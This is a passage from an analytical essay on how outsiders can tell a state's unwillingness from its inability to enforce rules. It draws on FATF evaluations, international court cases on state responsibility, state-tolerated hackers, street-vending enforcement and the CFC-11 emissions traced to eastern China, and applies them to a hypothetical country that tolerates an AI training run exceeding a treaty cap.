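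The tax havens are hard to explain on this account. They faced heavy pressure and sold confidentiality, so Walter's conditions point to mock compliance, yet their providers were the most careful in the experiment. Compliance may have lost them less business than expected, because a customer who gives his passport to a discreet provider can still keep his name out of public records. Or the havens may have judged that another blacklisting would cost them more than turning customers away.

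Carney (2011), in *Financial Regulatory Harmonization in East Asia*, writes that actors in the region "generally feign compliance" with international rules. "Feign" implies an intent to deceive, which lax supervision alone does not prove. Applying strict rules on bad loans during a banking crisis might have forced a supervisor to close banks that the economy needed. Delaying enforcement could have been sensible policy, but a government that did so while telling its lenders that it was enforcing the rules was still deceiving them.

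### How the FATF came to rate results

The FATF's earlier evaluations combined questionnaires, a visit and a debate among member states, and graded each country mainly on its laws. When the FATF revised its standards in 2012 and 2013, it began to rate a country's laws and powers (technical compliance) separately from what they achieve (effectiveness). Its members adopted evaluations of Canada and Türkiye in June 2026 that covered both, and evaluated countries now also receive a roadmap with deadlines (FATF, 2026).

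Effectiveness includes supervision, prosecutions, confiscation of criminal money and cooperation with other countries. An assessor rating the imaginary island's technical compliance would read its passport law and give it a good grade. To judge effectiveness, the assessor might ask how many providers the two supervisors had visited and whether they had fined any. The assessor might also ask the police how long it took to identify an owner in their last ten cases, and whether the name was correct. The island's signed forms would not contain this information.

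The FATF's executive secretary, David Lewis, said in 2019 that the measures expected of banks had "a 100% failure rate", and elsewhere that "everyone is doing badly". In 2021 its president, Marcus Pleyer, complained that most supervisors and compliance officers took a "basic tick-box approach". Findley, Gullo and colleagues quote both men. For years the FATF itself judged countries largely by whether they had the right documents, so officials may simply have learned to produce them, without intending to evade the rules.

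A low effectiveness rating shows that a country is not getting results, but it doesn't show whether the country is unable or unwilling to get them. In October 2026 the FATF agreed to introduce tailored assessments for countries with low capacity, so that they can start with the reforms that matter most (The Tribune, *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats*). That is sensible for a government with few trained investigators, but it also gives other governments a reason to be classed as low-capacity, the same incentive that Bapat and colleagues describe for sponsors of terrorism.

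### The United Arab Emirates

The Emirates, which is also a hub for rerouted goods, is too rich to claim it lacks money. In *United Arab Emirates' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing*, its account of its 2020 evaluation, the FATF acknowledged that the country had recently strengthened its laws, but qualified this by pointing to the country's role in global finance. In 2022 the FATF put the Emirates on its "grey list" of countries under closer monitoring. It cited risks in banking, property and precious metals and stones, according to *UAE dropped from financial crime watch list in win for nation*, a news report reposted by MCAC.

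The United Arab Emirates' legal grades continued to rise while it was on the list. FATF's *The United Arab Emirates' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2023) reports upgrades on three standards and full compliance with 15 of the 40. FATF's *3rd Enhanced Follow-up Report for the United Arab Emirates* (2023) shows that these upgrades concerned only technical compliance.

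The FATF took the UAE off the grey list in February 2024, and anti-corruption groups criticised the decision, according to GRIP's *UAE removed from FATF money laundering, terrorism financing watchlist*. To leave the list, a country must complete an agreed action plan and satisfy visiting assessors. Removal is therefore evidence that a country has done more than pass new laws, although the plan covers only the weaknesses the FATF has singled out.

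The Emirates passed another money-laundering law in 2025 and by 2026 was preparing for its next evaluation. Officials said their national strategy was 95 percent complete, according to Emirates 24/7's *'National Anti-Money Laundering Committee' launches 2025 Annual Report*, but that figure doesn't measure the strategy's effect on money laundering. The government also says it confiscated 4.23 billion dirhams (about $1.15 billion) in 2025, according to Gulf News' *UAE confiscates Dh4.23 billion in 2025 anti-money laundering crackdown*. This figure is more informative, because a state that didn't enforce its laws would confiscate very little. But without an estimate of how much criminal money passes through the country, nobody can tell whether the amount confiscated is a large share of it.

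*UAE records strong AML/CFT/CPF performance in 2025* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM, adds that requests from abroad for legal assistance rose from 492 to 516. That figure measures demand from foreign prosecutors, so an assessor would need to know how many requests the Emirates answered, and how quickly.

The Emirates acted after the listing, which suggests it could have done more before 2022. Money laundering may have been a low priority until then, or officials may have tolerated it because the business was profitable. Some of the delay could also have been unavoidable, since even a rich country needs time to train financial investigators. The public record of the listing and removal does not show which explanation is right.

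### Can a country prepare for the assessors?

Critics of these evaluations can object that states judge one another for political reasons and know in advance when the assessors will come. The early blacklists support the first objection, since they mostly named tax havens, while providers in the FATF's founding countries later did worse in the experiment. Findley, Gullo and colleagues call this a double standard.

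The Emirates also shows how familiar a country can become with the evaluation process. In 2026 it held the presidency of the FATF's regional body for the Middle East and North Africa. The president, Hamid Saif AlZaabi, is also secretary-general of the Emirates' own anti-money-laundering committee. In January the country hosted a workshop where seven national delegations received help with their action plans, according to WAM's *UAE hosts workshop to support FATF Joint Working Group* (2026). In November the regional body's members heard the United States and Türkiye describe their experience of being evaluated, according to WAM's *43rd MENAFATF Plenary Meeting concludes in Abu Dhabi* (2026). Holding the presidency teaches a government what assessors look for, though it is no sign of favouritism, since Bahrain holds it next.

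Evaluations are partly meant to make governments prepare. A government that inspects its providers and trains investigators because assessors are coming makes money laundering harder. Preparation is misleading when it improves only what the assessors see, for instance when officials show them ten well-run cases out of a thousand. Assessors can reduce this risk by choosing the files themselves and by asking other governments how the country handled their requests. The EU would be useful to ask, since its regular dialogue with the Emirates on financial crime covers judicial cooperation.

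Undercover purchases are harder to prepare for, because a provider does not know which customer is the tester. They also do not depend on a vote among states, though someone must still choose which countries and firms to test. But they test only the first step, which is collecting identification. A provider that asks every customer for a passport passes, even if its government would never make it hand the file to a prosecutor. An AI agreement could use similar test purchases.

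## When does a state answer in law for private actors it tolerates?

A state is not automatically responsible under international law for what private actors do on its territory. To hold Arland responsible for the company's oversized training run, another government would have to show either that the run counts as Arland's own act, which is called attribution, or that Arland broke its own duty to prevent it. That duty usually requires due diligence, so Arland breaches it by making too little effort, whatever the result.

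### When a private act counts as the state's own

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its 2001 *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*. A state answers for its organs, such as ministries and the army (Article 4), and for bodies that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a firm that runs prisons (Article 5). It remains responsible even when they exceed their instructions (Article 7). It also answers for private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8), and for conduct it later acknowledges and adopts as its own (Article 11).

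Disputes about proxies are mostly about what "control" means in Article 8. In the 1980s the United States funded, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, ruled in *Nicaragua* (1986) that this support did not make the contras' abuses acts of the United States. For that, the United States would have had to have "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred. The ICJ did find that arming and training the contras was unlawful. A state can therefore be responsible for helping a group without being responsible for what the group does.

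The criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test. In *Tadić* (1999), its appeals chamber held that a state answers for an organised armed group under its "overall control", meaning that the state finances or equips the group and also helps plan its military activity. Nobody has to prove that the state directed each operation. The chamber found that Yugoslavia had this control over the Bosnian Serb army.

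The ICJ rejected the overall control test in *Bosnian Genocide* (2007), a case about the Bosnian Serb army's murder of more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995. The ICJ accepted that the army could not have carried out its most significant operations without Yugoslav support. But the Bosnian Serb leaders had disagreed with Belgrade over strategy, which suggested some independence, and nothing showed that Belgrade had ordered or controlled the massacre. The judges thought the test stretched the link between a state's conduct and its responsibility "almost to breaking point". They added that the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried individuals and had not needed to rule on the responsibility of states.

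Under the ICJ's test, a claimant must show that the state instructed or effectively controlled each operation in which a violation occurred. A sponsor can pay a group for years and avoid attribution by leaving the worst decisions to the group. The state's capacity to stop the group is irrelevant to attribution. The training run was Arland's act if its security service told the company to exceed the cap, but not if the service only knew about the run and said nothing, even if the government could easily have stopped it.

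### What a state must do about private harm

A state's tolerance of private actors is easier to challenge as a failure of due diligence. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Albania denied knowing about the mines. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the ICJ held that control of territory does not by itself prove knowledge of what happens there. But it allowed a victim state to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, because that state cannot investigate on another's territory. Albania had kept a close watch on the strait, and experts found that lookouts on the coast would have noticed anyone laying mines. The ICJ concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships, though it never established who laid them.

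According to the judgment, a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. This probably does not help Washington against the chip hubs, because they never agreed to its export controls, and due diligence governs only how hard a state must try to meet an obligation it already has.

In *Tehran Hostages* (1980), the state's ability to act was easier to establish. The ICJ found no proof that the militants who seized the American embassy in November 1979 were acting for Iran when they broke in. But the Iranian authorities knew what was happening, had received calls for help, and had ended an earlier attack on the same embassy that February. The ICJ concluded that their inaction came from more than negligence or a lack of means. About two weeks into the occupation, Ayatollah Khomeini declared that the hostages would stay until the United States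 handed over the former Shah. That endorsement turned the continuing occupation into an act of the state. A government that benefits from a private breach therefore has a legal reason not to endorse it.

The leaders in Belgrade were more guarded about Srebrenica. On 14 July 1995, during the killings, European negotiator Carl Bildt asked Serbian president Slobodan Milošević to arrange access to the prisoners. Milošević seemed to agree but said that he did not control the matter. A few hours later Bosnian Serb commander Ratko Mladić joined the meeting, and Milošević's intervention helped produce an agreement in principle.

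The ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007) explains that Yugoslavia's duty to prevent genocide was separate from its duty not to commit it. The duty to prevent begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. How much the state must do depends on its capacity to influence the people involved, which varies with distance, political and other ties, and what the law allows it to do. Yugoslavia had closer ties to the Bosnian Serbs than any other state did. The ICJ found that Yugoslavia's claim to be powerless "hardly tallies with their known influence" over the Bosnian Serb army, and held that Yugoslavia had breached the duty to prevent.

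This reasoning weakens a plea like Arland's because a claimant need not prove that the state definitely had the power to prevent the harm, only that it had means to try and manifestly did not use them. The state also cannot defend itself by proving that its best efforts would have failed. Arland may be right that six inspectors could not have detected the company's false returns, but it would still have to explain what those inspectors did.

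That argument matters again, however, when a court decides on compensation. Bosnia received no compensation for the failure to prevent the massacre, because the judges could not conclude that Yugoslav efforts would have averted it. Its only remedy for that breach was the ruling that Serbia had broken the law. The ICJ also confined its analysis to the Genocide Convention, so the details do not automatically apply to other treaties.

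The case also concerned Mladić, whom the Yugoslav tribunal had charged with genocide. The ICJ cited plentiful information that he had spent long periods in Serbia and was still there, and held that the authorities were not doing what they reasonably could to find and arrest him. Serbian police arrested him in northern Serbia in 2011, four years after the judgment.

The law on fishing vessels is a closer parallel to a rule on private companies. A group of West African states asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) when a flag state, the country where a ship is registered, is liable for illegal fishing in their waters. According to ITLOS's *Tribunal Delivers Its Advisory Opinion Regarding Illegal, Unreported and Unregulated Fishing Activities* (2015), the flag state is liable only if it fails in its own duty of due diligence, and a ship's violation is not in itself attributable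 to it. Chatham House, a London research institute, quotes the tribunal's demanding description of that duty: "to deploy adequate means, to exercise best possible efforts, to do the utmost".

A flag state that receives a report of illegal fishing must investigate, take any appropriate action, and tell the reporting state what it did. The reporting state knows whether it got an answer, so it can detect a breach without access to the flag state's budget or its officials' motives. But a summary by CFFA, a group that campaigns on fisheries agreements, notes that how often a state's ships fish illegally does not decide whether the state breached its duty. Similarly, the EU could ban certain exports to Kyrgyzstan because of its trade figures, but such figures alone would not prove a failure of due diligence.

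The ICJ applied similar reasoning to greenhouse gases in its advisory opinion of July 2025. The court said a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private emitters, even though their emissions are not attributable to it. The standard of reasonable effort depends on national circumstances and rises as a country's capacity grows. The opinion is not binding, but it makes it harder for a government to keep using an excuse from when it was poorer.

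### When inability excuses a state

The best historical parallel to Arland is Britain. In 1862 a Liverpool shipyard built a warship, the *Alabama*, for the Confederate states in the American Civil War. The American minister in London gave the British government evidence about the ship. Officials sent the papers to a senior legal adviser who, unknown to them, had suffered a mental breakdown, and several days passed. The ship left on 29 July, the day the government's lawyers advised seizing it, and went on to destroy dozens of American merchant vessels. (From Washington this looked like sympathy for the Confederacy, which some British politicians did feel, but the adviser's illness was real.)

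Britain later argued that it had done what its own law allowed. An arbitration tribunal in Geneva ruled in 1872 that a government could not excuse a lack of due diligence by saying its legal powers were inadequate, and ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million in gold for the damage done by the *Alabama* and other ships. The award is weaker as a general precedent because Britain and the United States had agreed by treaty on the rules the tribunal would apply, and Britain denied that those rules had been law in 1862. The principle still fits a government that says it has no power to demand a data centre's electricity records, since it could have passed a law giving itself that power.

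A government is more likely to succeed in pleading inability when it barely controls the area. Uganda accused Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, of tolerating rebels who attacked Uganda from across the border. In *Armed Activities* (2005), the ICJ considered the remote, mountainous terrain and the near absence of central government there, and declined to treat Zaire's inaction as tolerance. Judge Pieter Kooijmans disagreed because he thought Zaire should have had to show that it had tried. The burden of proof matters a great deal here because an honest government with few inspectors can produce reports of their visits, whereas a foreign claimant would struggle to prove that the government could have made more visits.

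A state can also plead force majeure, a defence for conduct that would otherwise be unlawful. Under Article 23 of the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond the state's control must have made performance "materially impossible". Greater difficulty or expense is not enough. A state that loses part of its territory to rebels might qualify. A state cannot use the defence if the situation is due to its own conduct or if it had accepted the risk. The commission interprets this exclusion narrowly in its commentary, so a state that contributed unwittingly and in good faith may still be excused.

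Arland's staff shortage would fail the test for force majeure, because inspecting forty data centres with six people is difficult rather than impossible, and the shortage came from a budget that parliament chose. But Arland may not need force majeure. If its treaty duty is only to make reasonable efforts, it can argue that its six inspectors did all they could. Whether that argument succeeds depends on whether a court would also consider the earlier budget decision. The commission's work on cross-border environmental harm supports considering it, because the commission expects states to maintain an adequate administrative apparatus, and even poor states to keep up a minimum of vigilance. However, none of these cases involved an inspectorate that a government had deliberately kept small, so the law on chosen incapacity remains uncertain.

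### Where "unwilling" and "unable" have the same effect

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for crimes such as genocide, and is meant to step in only when national courts do not. Under Article 17 of its statute, it can take a case that a state is already investigating or prosecuting only if the state is "unwilling or unable genuinely" to do so. Signs that a state is unwilling can include proceedings designed to shield the suspect and delays inconsistent with an intention to prosecute. A state is unable if its justice system has collapsed or is unavailable and it therefore cannot, for example, obtain the suspect or the evidence.

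Libya wanted to try Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, a son of its former ruler, but a militia in the town of Zintan was holding him and would not hand him over to the capital. In 2013 ICC judges found that Libya was unable to try him and did not decide whether it was also unwilling. If no state is investigating or prosecuting a case, the judges don't have to find either. The appeals chamber ruled in *Katanga* (2009) that such a case is open to the ICC without any inquiry into why no state has acted. This intent-neutral response is tolerable partly because the consequence is mild, since the state loses control of one case but faces no penalty.

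A more contested doctrine uses the same words, "unable or unwilling", to justify military force. In *The Unable or Unwilling Doctrine*, Blum and Goldberg (2022) describe the claim that a state facing imminent danger from an armed group may attack it inside another country, without that country's consent or the Security Council's permission, if the country is unable or unwilling to deal with the group itself. American governments have made this argument since at least the 1970s. Blum and Goldberg count at least ten countries that openly endorse it. Russia used it to justify attacks on Chechen rebels in Georgia but backed away from it when other countries intervened in Syria.

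Supporters of the doctrine argue that armed groups have become more powerful while some of the states they operate from have become weaker, and that the tests for attribution are too strict to protect victims. Critics reply that the UN Charter allows defensive force only against attacks by another state or by forces acting for it. For other threats, they say, a government must use diplomacy, extradition or the Security Council. Some call the doctrine a self-serving invention of a few powerful countries. The critics have the stronger case that the doctrine is not settled law, since many states have never accepted it. But their alternatives offer little to a country facing an attack next week if the host state does not cooperate and a permanent member of the Council vetoes action.

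Blum and Goldberg accept a narrow version of the doctrine but base it on necessity rather than self-defence. Anglo-American law lets someone enter a neighbour's land in an emergency, but they must pay for any damage they cause. By analogy, a state that attacks a group in a country unable to stop it should compensate that country for harm to people and property that were not legitimate targets. A country that was unwilling to stop the group would lose some or all of its claim. Because compensation would depend on whether the host was unable or unwilling, the host would have a reason to plead incapacity and the attacker would have a reason to allege bad faith.

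They also ask whether this reasoning, if it permits killing a terrorist abroad, might permit bombing a foreign chemical plant that threatens irreversible environmental damage. So far, international law has generally not treated non-military harm as grounds for entering another state, and a dangerous AI training run would raise the same problem.

### Hackers between tolerance and control

A government can give private attackers a good deal of help, short of effective control, before their acts count as its own in law. In *Beyond Attribution* (2012), the American cyber conflict scholar Jason Healey divides this range into ten kinds of state responsibility for a cyberattack. The last column below applies the court cases to his categories and is not part of his scheme.

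| Healey's category | What the government does | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Helps to stop the attack | No breach |
| Prohibited but inadequate | Cooperates but cannot stop it | No breach if it made reasonable efforts |
| Ignored | Knows and takes no official action | Possible failure of due diligence |
| Encouraged | Encourages attackers as a matter of policy | As above; attribution if it adopts the attack as its own |
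| Shaped | Gives some support | As above; the support may itself be unlawful |
| Coordinated | Suggests targets, timing or other details | Attribution disputed |
| Ordered | Directs private attackers | Attribution |
| Rogue-conducted | Loses control of members of its own cyber forces, who attack | Attribution if they acted in an official capacity |
| Executed | Attacks with its own forces | Attribution |
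| Integrated | Attacks with its own forces and private attackers together | Attribution, at least for its own part |

Healey wanted governments to spend less effort identifying the person who carried out an attack and more effort deciding which state should answer for it. His categories help with that, but a government can move between them from one week to the next.

Tim Maurer's *Cyber Mercenaries* (2018) divides the relationships behind such attacks into three types. Under delegation, a state hires a proxy and supervises it closely, as with a defence contractor. Under orchestration, a state supports a group that already shares its aims, and supervises it more loosely. Under sanctioning, a state knowingly tolerates a group that it could act against. Maurer's main examples of sanctioning come from the former Soviet Union.

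Russia's treatment of ransomware groups, which lock a victim's computers and demand payment, shows why it is hard to hold a state legally responsible for private attacks it sanctions. In May 2021 the group DarkSide disrupted Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel pipeline. President Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was involved, but that Russia had "some responsibility to deal with this". He was making a due diligence argument. Over the following months, American officials gave Russia information about suspects.

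On 14 January 2022 Russia's security service, the FSB, announced that it had raided 25 addresses linked to 14 members of another group, REvil, at the request of the United States. An American official said one of those arrested was behind the pipeline attack. The arrests show that Russia could act against these suspects once it decided to, but not that it had known earlier where to find them, since the FSB said American information had prompted the investigation. Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later, and Moscow said Washington had then closed the channel for cooperation. Russian courts eventually convicted eight of the men, mainly over stolen payment data and malware rather than the attacks on American companies. Four were released in June 2025 because they had already served their time.

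Some of the alleged links go beyond tolerance. The US Treasury said in 2019 that Maksim Yakubets, the leader of a Russian group called Evil Corp, had worked for the FSB. In 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency said that Russian intelligence services had tasked the group with operations against NATO countries. If so, Russia would be responsible for those operations. It would not automatically be responsible for the ransomware attacks that the same people carried out for profit, because the ICJ's test has to be met for each operation.

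Due diligence would close some of this gap, but states disagree about whether it binds them in cyberspace. A UN group of government experts agreed in 2015 on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let their territory be used for unlawful cyber operations. Britain argued in 2021 that state practice did not yet support a specific binding rule. Its reluctance is understandable, since a binding duty would also apply to attacks that pass through British servers.

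The Chinese company i-Soon shows that even paid work can fall outside attribution. Its internal files leaked in February 2024, and a year later American prosecutors charged eight of its employees and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security. They allege that i-Soon worked for at least 43 bureaus of that ministry and the Ministry of State Security, at a price of $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. i-Soon allegedly did some of the hacking at the ministries' request and some on its own initiative, offering the stolen data for sale afterward.

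If the allegations are true, the requested break-ins are China's acts, because i-Soon was following instructions. Break-ins that i-Soon made in the hope of finding a buyer are harder to attribute to China. A ministry that secretly buys the stolen data afterwards did not order the theft, and has not publicly adopted it as Khomeini adopted the embassy occupation. China could still be at fault for failing to stop a company whose methods its officials knew. The ministries could also get much of what they wanted without giving instructions, by letting contractors guess what to steal and paying only for the data they liked.

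## How can outsiders tell unwillingness from inability?

A court can take years to decide whether a government did enough to stop a private company. Arland's partners have to form a view sooner, usually without leaked files like i-Soon's. Most of what they can observe is how Arland's government behaves, and five questions help them interpret it:

- Does the state enforce comparable rules well?
- Does it spare particular offenders?
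- Does it accept help that would work?
- Does enforcement change quickly when incentives change?
- Who gains from the violations?

### Street vendors in three cities

These questions are easier to study inside a city than between states, because a researcher can visit the offices involved and count the violations. In *Forbearance*, the political scientist Alisha Holland (2016) defines forbearance as the "intentional and revocable nonenforcement of law", which is close to deliberate lax enforcement. She argues that politicians in developing countries often choose not to enforce laws, whereas the usual explanation is that governments lack money or can't control their officials.

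Holland (2015), in *The Distributive Politics of Enforcement*, tested this on unlicensed street vending in 89 districts of Bogotá, Lima and Santiago. She interviewed the official in charge in each district, asked for the number of police operations and the number of vendors, and checked the answers against local records where she could. She needed both numbers because a district with few operations may simply have few vendors.

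In Lima and Santiago, each district elects its own mayor, while Bogotá elects one citywide mayor, who appoints the district administrators. Santiago and Bogotá both rely on the national police, so poor districts in those cities don't have to fund their own officers. If mayors tolerate vendors to win poor people's votes, poor districts should enforce less than richer ones in Lima and Santiago, but not in Bogotá.

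Holland found this pattern when she compared districts where half the residents were poor with districts where a tenth were, holding budgets and the number of vendors constant. The poorer districts carried out 78 percent fewer operations in Lima and 73 percent fewer in Santiago. In Bogotá, poverty made no significant difference, and the police went where the vendors were. Budgets had a small effect in Lima, where districts run their own police forces. They explained 1.5 percent of the variation in enforcement there, while poverty explained 31 percent.

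Bogotá's record over time is also evidence against incapacity. The police carried out almost 3,000 operations under Antanas Mockus, whose support came mainly from richer voters, but fewer than 100 under his successor, Luis Garzón, whom poor voters favoured. The city was collecting more tax by then, and the number of vendors had fallen only slightly, from about 83,000 in 1996 to 79,000 in 2006. Garzón said he was "not going to tell the police to repress" (Holland, *Why all the illegal street vending*), and did not claim that the city lacked money.

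Some of her other results are weaker. Mayors who had already served a term seemed to enforce more in the poor districts of Lima, as she expected, but in Santiago they enforced less. Applying the method to treaties raises a larger difficulty. These mayors wanted voters to notice their tolerance, and more than two-thirds of the politicians she interviewed cited the "social cost" of enforcement as a reason to hold back in poor districts. A government breaking an international agreement would try to hide its reasons.

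### What each question can show

If a state enforces similar rules well, it probably has the means to enforce the neglected one. Holland's appendix to *Forbearance* makes this comparison for Santiago. It reports that police carried out fewer operations against vendors in poor districts but did not make fewer arrests for ordinary crimes there, and that these arrests rose with the number of crimes reported. The same police force handled both, so a general shortage of officers does not explain the difference, though Holland warns that the sample of 34 districts is very small.

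In Arland, partners could ask whether the tax office knows how much electricity each data centre buys. If it does, the government has much of the information it needs to notice an oversized training run. But an honest state could fail this test, because an accountant who can audit a power bill may be unable to tell what the chips were computing. Tax collection also pays for itself, so poor governments often do it better than anything else. A dishonest state could pass by running all its inspectorates badly, so that neglecting one looks normal.

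Sparing particular offenders is more specific evidence, since a shortage of inspectors should affect everyone. Suppose friends of Arland's government own twenty of its forty data centres, and the inspectorate has fined six, none of them among those twenty. If both groups break the rules equally often and inspectors choose their targets at random, this would happen by chance about 1 percent of the time:

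(20/40) × (19/39) × (18/38) × (17/37) × (16/36) × (15/35) ≈ 0.01

Inspectors seldom choose companies at random, though. Well-connected companies tend to be large, with good lawyers and complicated records, so an honest inspectorate with six people may go after easier cases first. A dishonest government could also avoid a pattern of favoritism by sparing every company, well-connected or not.

Outsiders can better tell unwillingness from inability if they know at which step enforcement stops. Bozçağa and Holland (2018), in *Enforcement Process Tracing*, follow enforcement decisions from one office to the next, using squatters in Colombian cities as one example. In Bogotá, an agency looks for illegal building with satellite images and inspectors, a district office opens a case, a court approves demolition, and the mayor signs the order. The city may lack capacity if most illegal buildings go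 undetected, but it probably doesn't if most cases reach the mayor and the orders go unsigned.

In Lima, Holland found that squatters faced eviction mainly from defence ministry land, a private mining concession and a site reserved for a wholesale market. Evictions that needed a local mayor's cooperation almost never went ahead. Arland's partners could likewise ask whether complaints about data centres go unresolved because an inspector is overworked or because a minister declines to sign.

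Offering help is the best way to test whether a government has chosen to be incapable. A government that wants to enforce the cap should welcome money for more inspectors, while one that wants an excuse has a reason to refuse. But the help has to fit the shortage. Arland could reasonably turn down a training course if its inspectors are well trained but too few. It may also have good reason to keep foreigners out of buildings that hold military or commercial secrets, especially if they come from a rival country. Partners can then offer to pay for Arland's own staff or to send inspectors from a neutral country. If Arland turns down every version, it probably objects to inspection itself.

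Accepting the money proves less than refusing it, because the government can still deny the new inspectors entry.

Enforcement that improves faster than a state could have built capacity suggests that the capacity was already there. A government can order its existing investigators to start work within a month, but it cannot train new ones that fast. Politicians' incentives can change government conduct that quickly. In urban Turkey, municipalities issued about twice as many building permits in the month before a local election as in the same month of other years, and a sudden increase in staff is unlikely to explain the difference.

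An honest state can fail this test too, because outside pressure often brings new information, as Russia's security service said happened before the REvil arrests. An honest state may also move its few inspectors from other work for a month but be unable to keep them there. A dishonest state can pass by improving slowly on purpose, though it then has to endure the pressure for longer.

Asking who gains from the violations identifies a motive, which is weaker evidence than conduct. Almost any state that hosts an industry collects some tax from firms that break the rules. Some hubs gained a lot from re-exports to Russia, for example, but their customs officers never saw many of the goods. The benefit can also be hard to see. Holland estimates that a place on the pavement in Lima was worth about $1,560 a year to a vendor, while one of the city's largest welfare programmes gave a poor family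 $115. Mayors could therefore give poor voters something valuable that appeared in no budget. In Arland, the hidden benefit might be that a security service quietly uses the company's model. Asking who gains is most useful at the start, for deciding how suspicious to be.

### The banned gas over eastern China

By 2010 the Montreal Protocol had banned production of CFC-11, a chlorofluorocarbon that manufacturers used to make insulating foam, almost everywhere. Old foam leaks the gas for decades, but the leaks should shrink every year. In May 2018 scientists reported in the journal *Nature* that global emissions had instead been rising since about 2013.

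A year later, in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) traced much of the rise to eastern China. Remote stations can show that someone is releasing more gas, but locating the source requires a station close enough to catch the plume before it mixes with the rest of the atmosphere. Two stations were close enough, at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma. They take readings frequently, so a mass of polluted air appears as a brief spike in their data.

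The spikes grew after 2012. Signals at stations outside Asia were consistent with falling emissions in those regions, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. The scientists then used weather data in computer models to simulate how the plumes had travelled, as they explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. The models pointed mainly to Shandong and Hebei provinces and the surrounding area.

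The team estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This was about 40 to 60 percent of the global increase, which implies that global emissions rose by roughly 12,000 to 17,500 tonnes a year. Nobody could say where the rest came from. Team members writing in The Conversation (2019) acknowledged that the global networks for detecting regional emissions had shortcomings, so other countries may have had illegal production that no station was placed to detect.

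The measurements also could not identify the factories. The campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency and the *New York Times* had reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*. Chinese authorities had found and closed some illegal plants over the preceding years. The treaty's parties discussed the problem at their 2018 meeting, and their technical panel wrote a report on the unexpected emissions.

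Emissions then fell sharply. Scientists used data from the same two stations to extend the estimates to 2019, using four methods. The stations' sensitivity to emissions from eastern China had barely changed since 2008, so a shift in the wind could not explain the drop.

| Period | CFC-11 emissions from eastern China (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 7,200 ± 1,500 |
| 2014–2017 | about 15,000 |
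| 2019 | 5,000 ± 1,000 |

The middle figure is the 2019 level plus the estimated fall of 10,000 tonnes (± 3,000). Emissions therefore fell by about two-thirds within a few years.

Production probably fell even earlier. Factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride, and the process can also yield a related gas, CFC-12. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 were higher than expected after 2013, then fell one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did. This suggests that production dropped during 2017 and 2018 while existing foam kept leaking CFC-11. In 2019, foam and other products in eastern China may have held up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than before 2013, though the ozone layer's recovery does not seem to have been substantially delayed.

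On the fourth test, China looks like a state that had the means all along, although this is less clear for 2013 than for 2018. It did not need ten years of foreign aid to build an inspectorate, and by 2018 its officials could evidently close plants or frighten their owners into stopping. In 2013 China had the police and legal powers to close illegal plants, but officials may not have known where the plants were. Foreign scientists and journalists supplied some of that information by pointing to a region and an industry.

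The dates complicate the inference further. If production began to fall in 2017, the *Nature* paper of May 2018 cannot have started the decline. Scientists had discussed the odd readings at American conferences in 2016, and the earlier plant closures may have had some effect. Outsiders can use a rapid change as evidence only if they know when both the government's incentives and its conduct changed, and here neither date is certain.

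Beijing also had no obvious motive to tolerate the illegal production deliberately. Foam makers and illegal producers presumably profited, but the national government would have gained very little. It seems most likely that the national government gave enforcement low priority, and perhaps some local officials ignored the violations. But China could have set up its own monitoring stations or tested the foam on sale, so its ignorance may have been partly deliberate.

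The measurements established that someone was making a banned gas in a particular region. The treaty's parties never had to settle whether the officials responsible had been ignorant, busy or corrupt, because the remedy in each case was to find the plants and close them. Trying to prove intent would have taken longer and might have failed. It would also have given China, which could act on the measurements, a reason to dispute them.

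### How far should two signs move a judgement?

Outsiders who need to judge intent can use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs as evidence arrives. As an example with invented numbers, suppose Arland's partners initially think there is a 30 percent chance that its government is unwilling to enforce the cap and a 70 percent chance that it is unable. Then Arland refuses fully funded help, which they think is three times as likely from an unwilling state as from an unable one. They also learn that it spares well-connected offenders, which they think is twice as likely from an unwilling state.

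The odds that Arland is unwilling start at 30 to 70, or 3/7. The partners multiply them by each ratio:

(3/7) × 3 × 2 = 18/7

Odds of 18 to 7 equal a probability of 18/25, or 72 percent. The same calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 imaginary states. In the table, 60 percent of unwilling states refuse help and 80 percent spare connected offenders. For unable states, the figures are 20 percent and 40 percent.

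| | Unwilling | Unable | Share unwilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Refuse funded help | 180 | 140 | 56% |
| Refuse help and spare connected offenders | 144 | 56 | 72% |

The last row depends on the two signs being independent, meaning that an unable state that refuses help is no more likely than other unable states to spare connected offenders. They may not be. Suppose a strict secrecy law leads Arland's government to turn down foreign inspectors and also keeps its own inspectors out of companies with defence contracts, which are often the best connected. Arland would then show both signs for one innocent reason.

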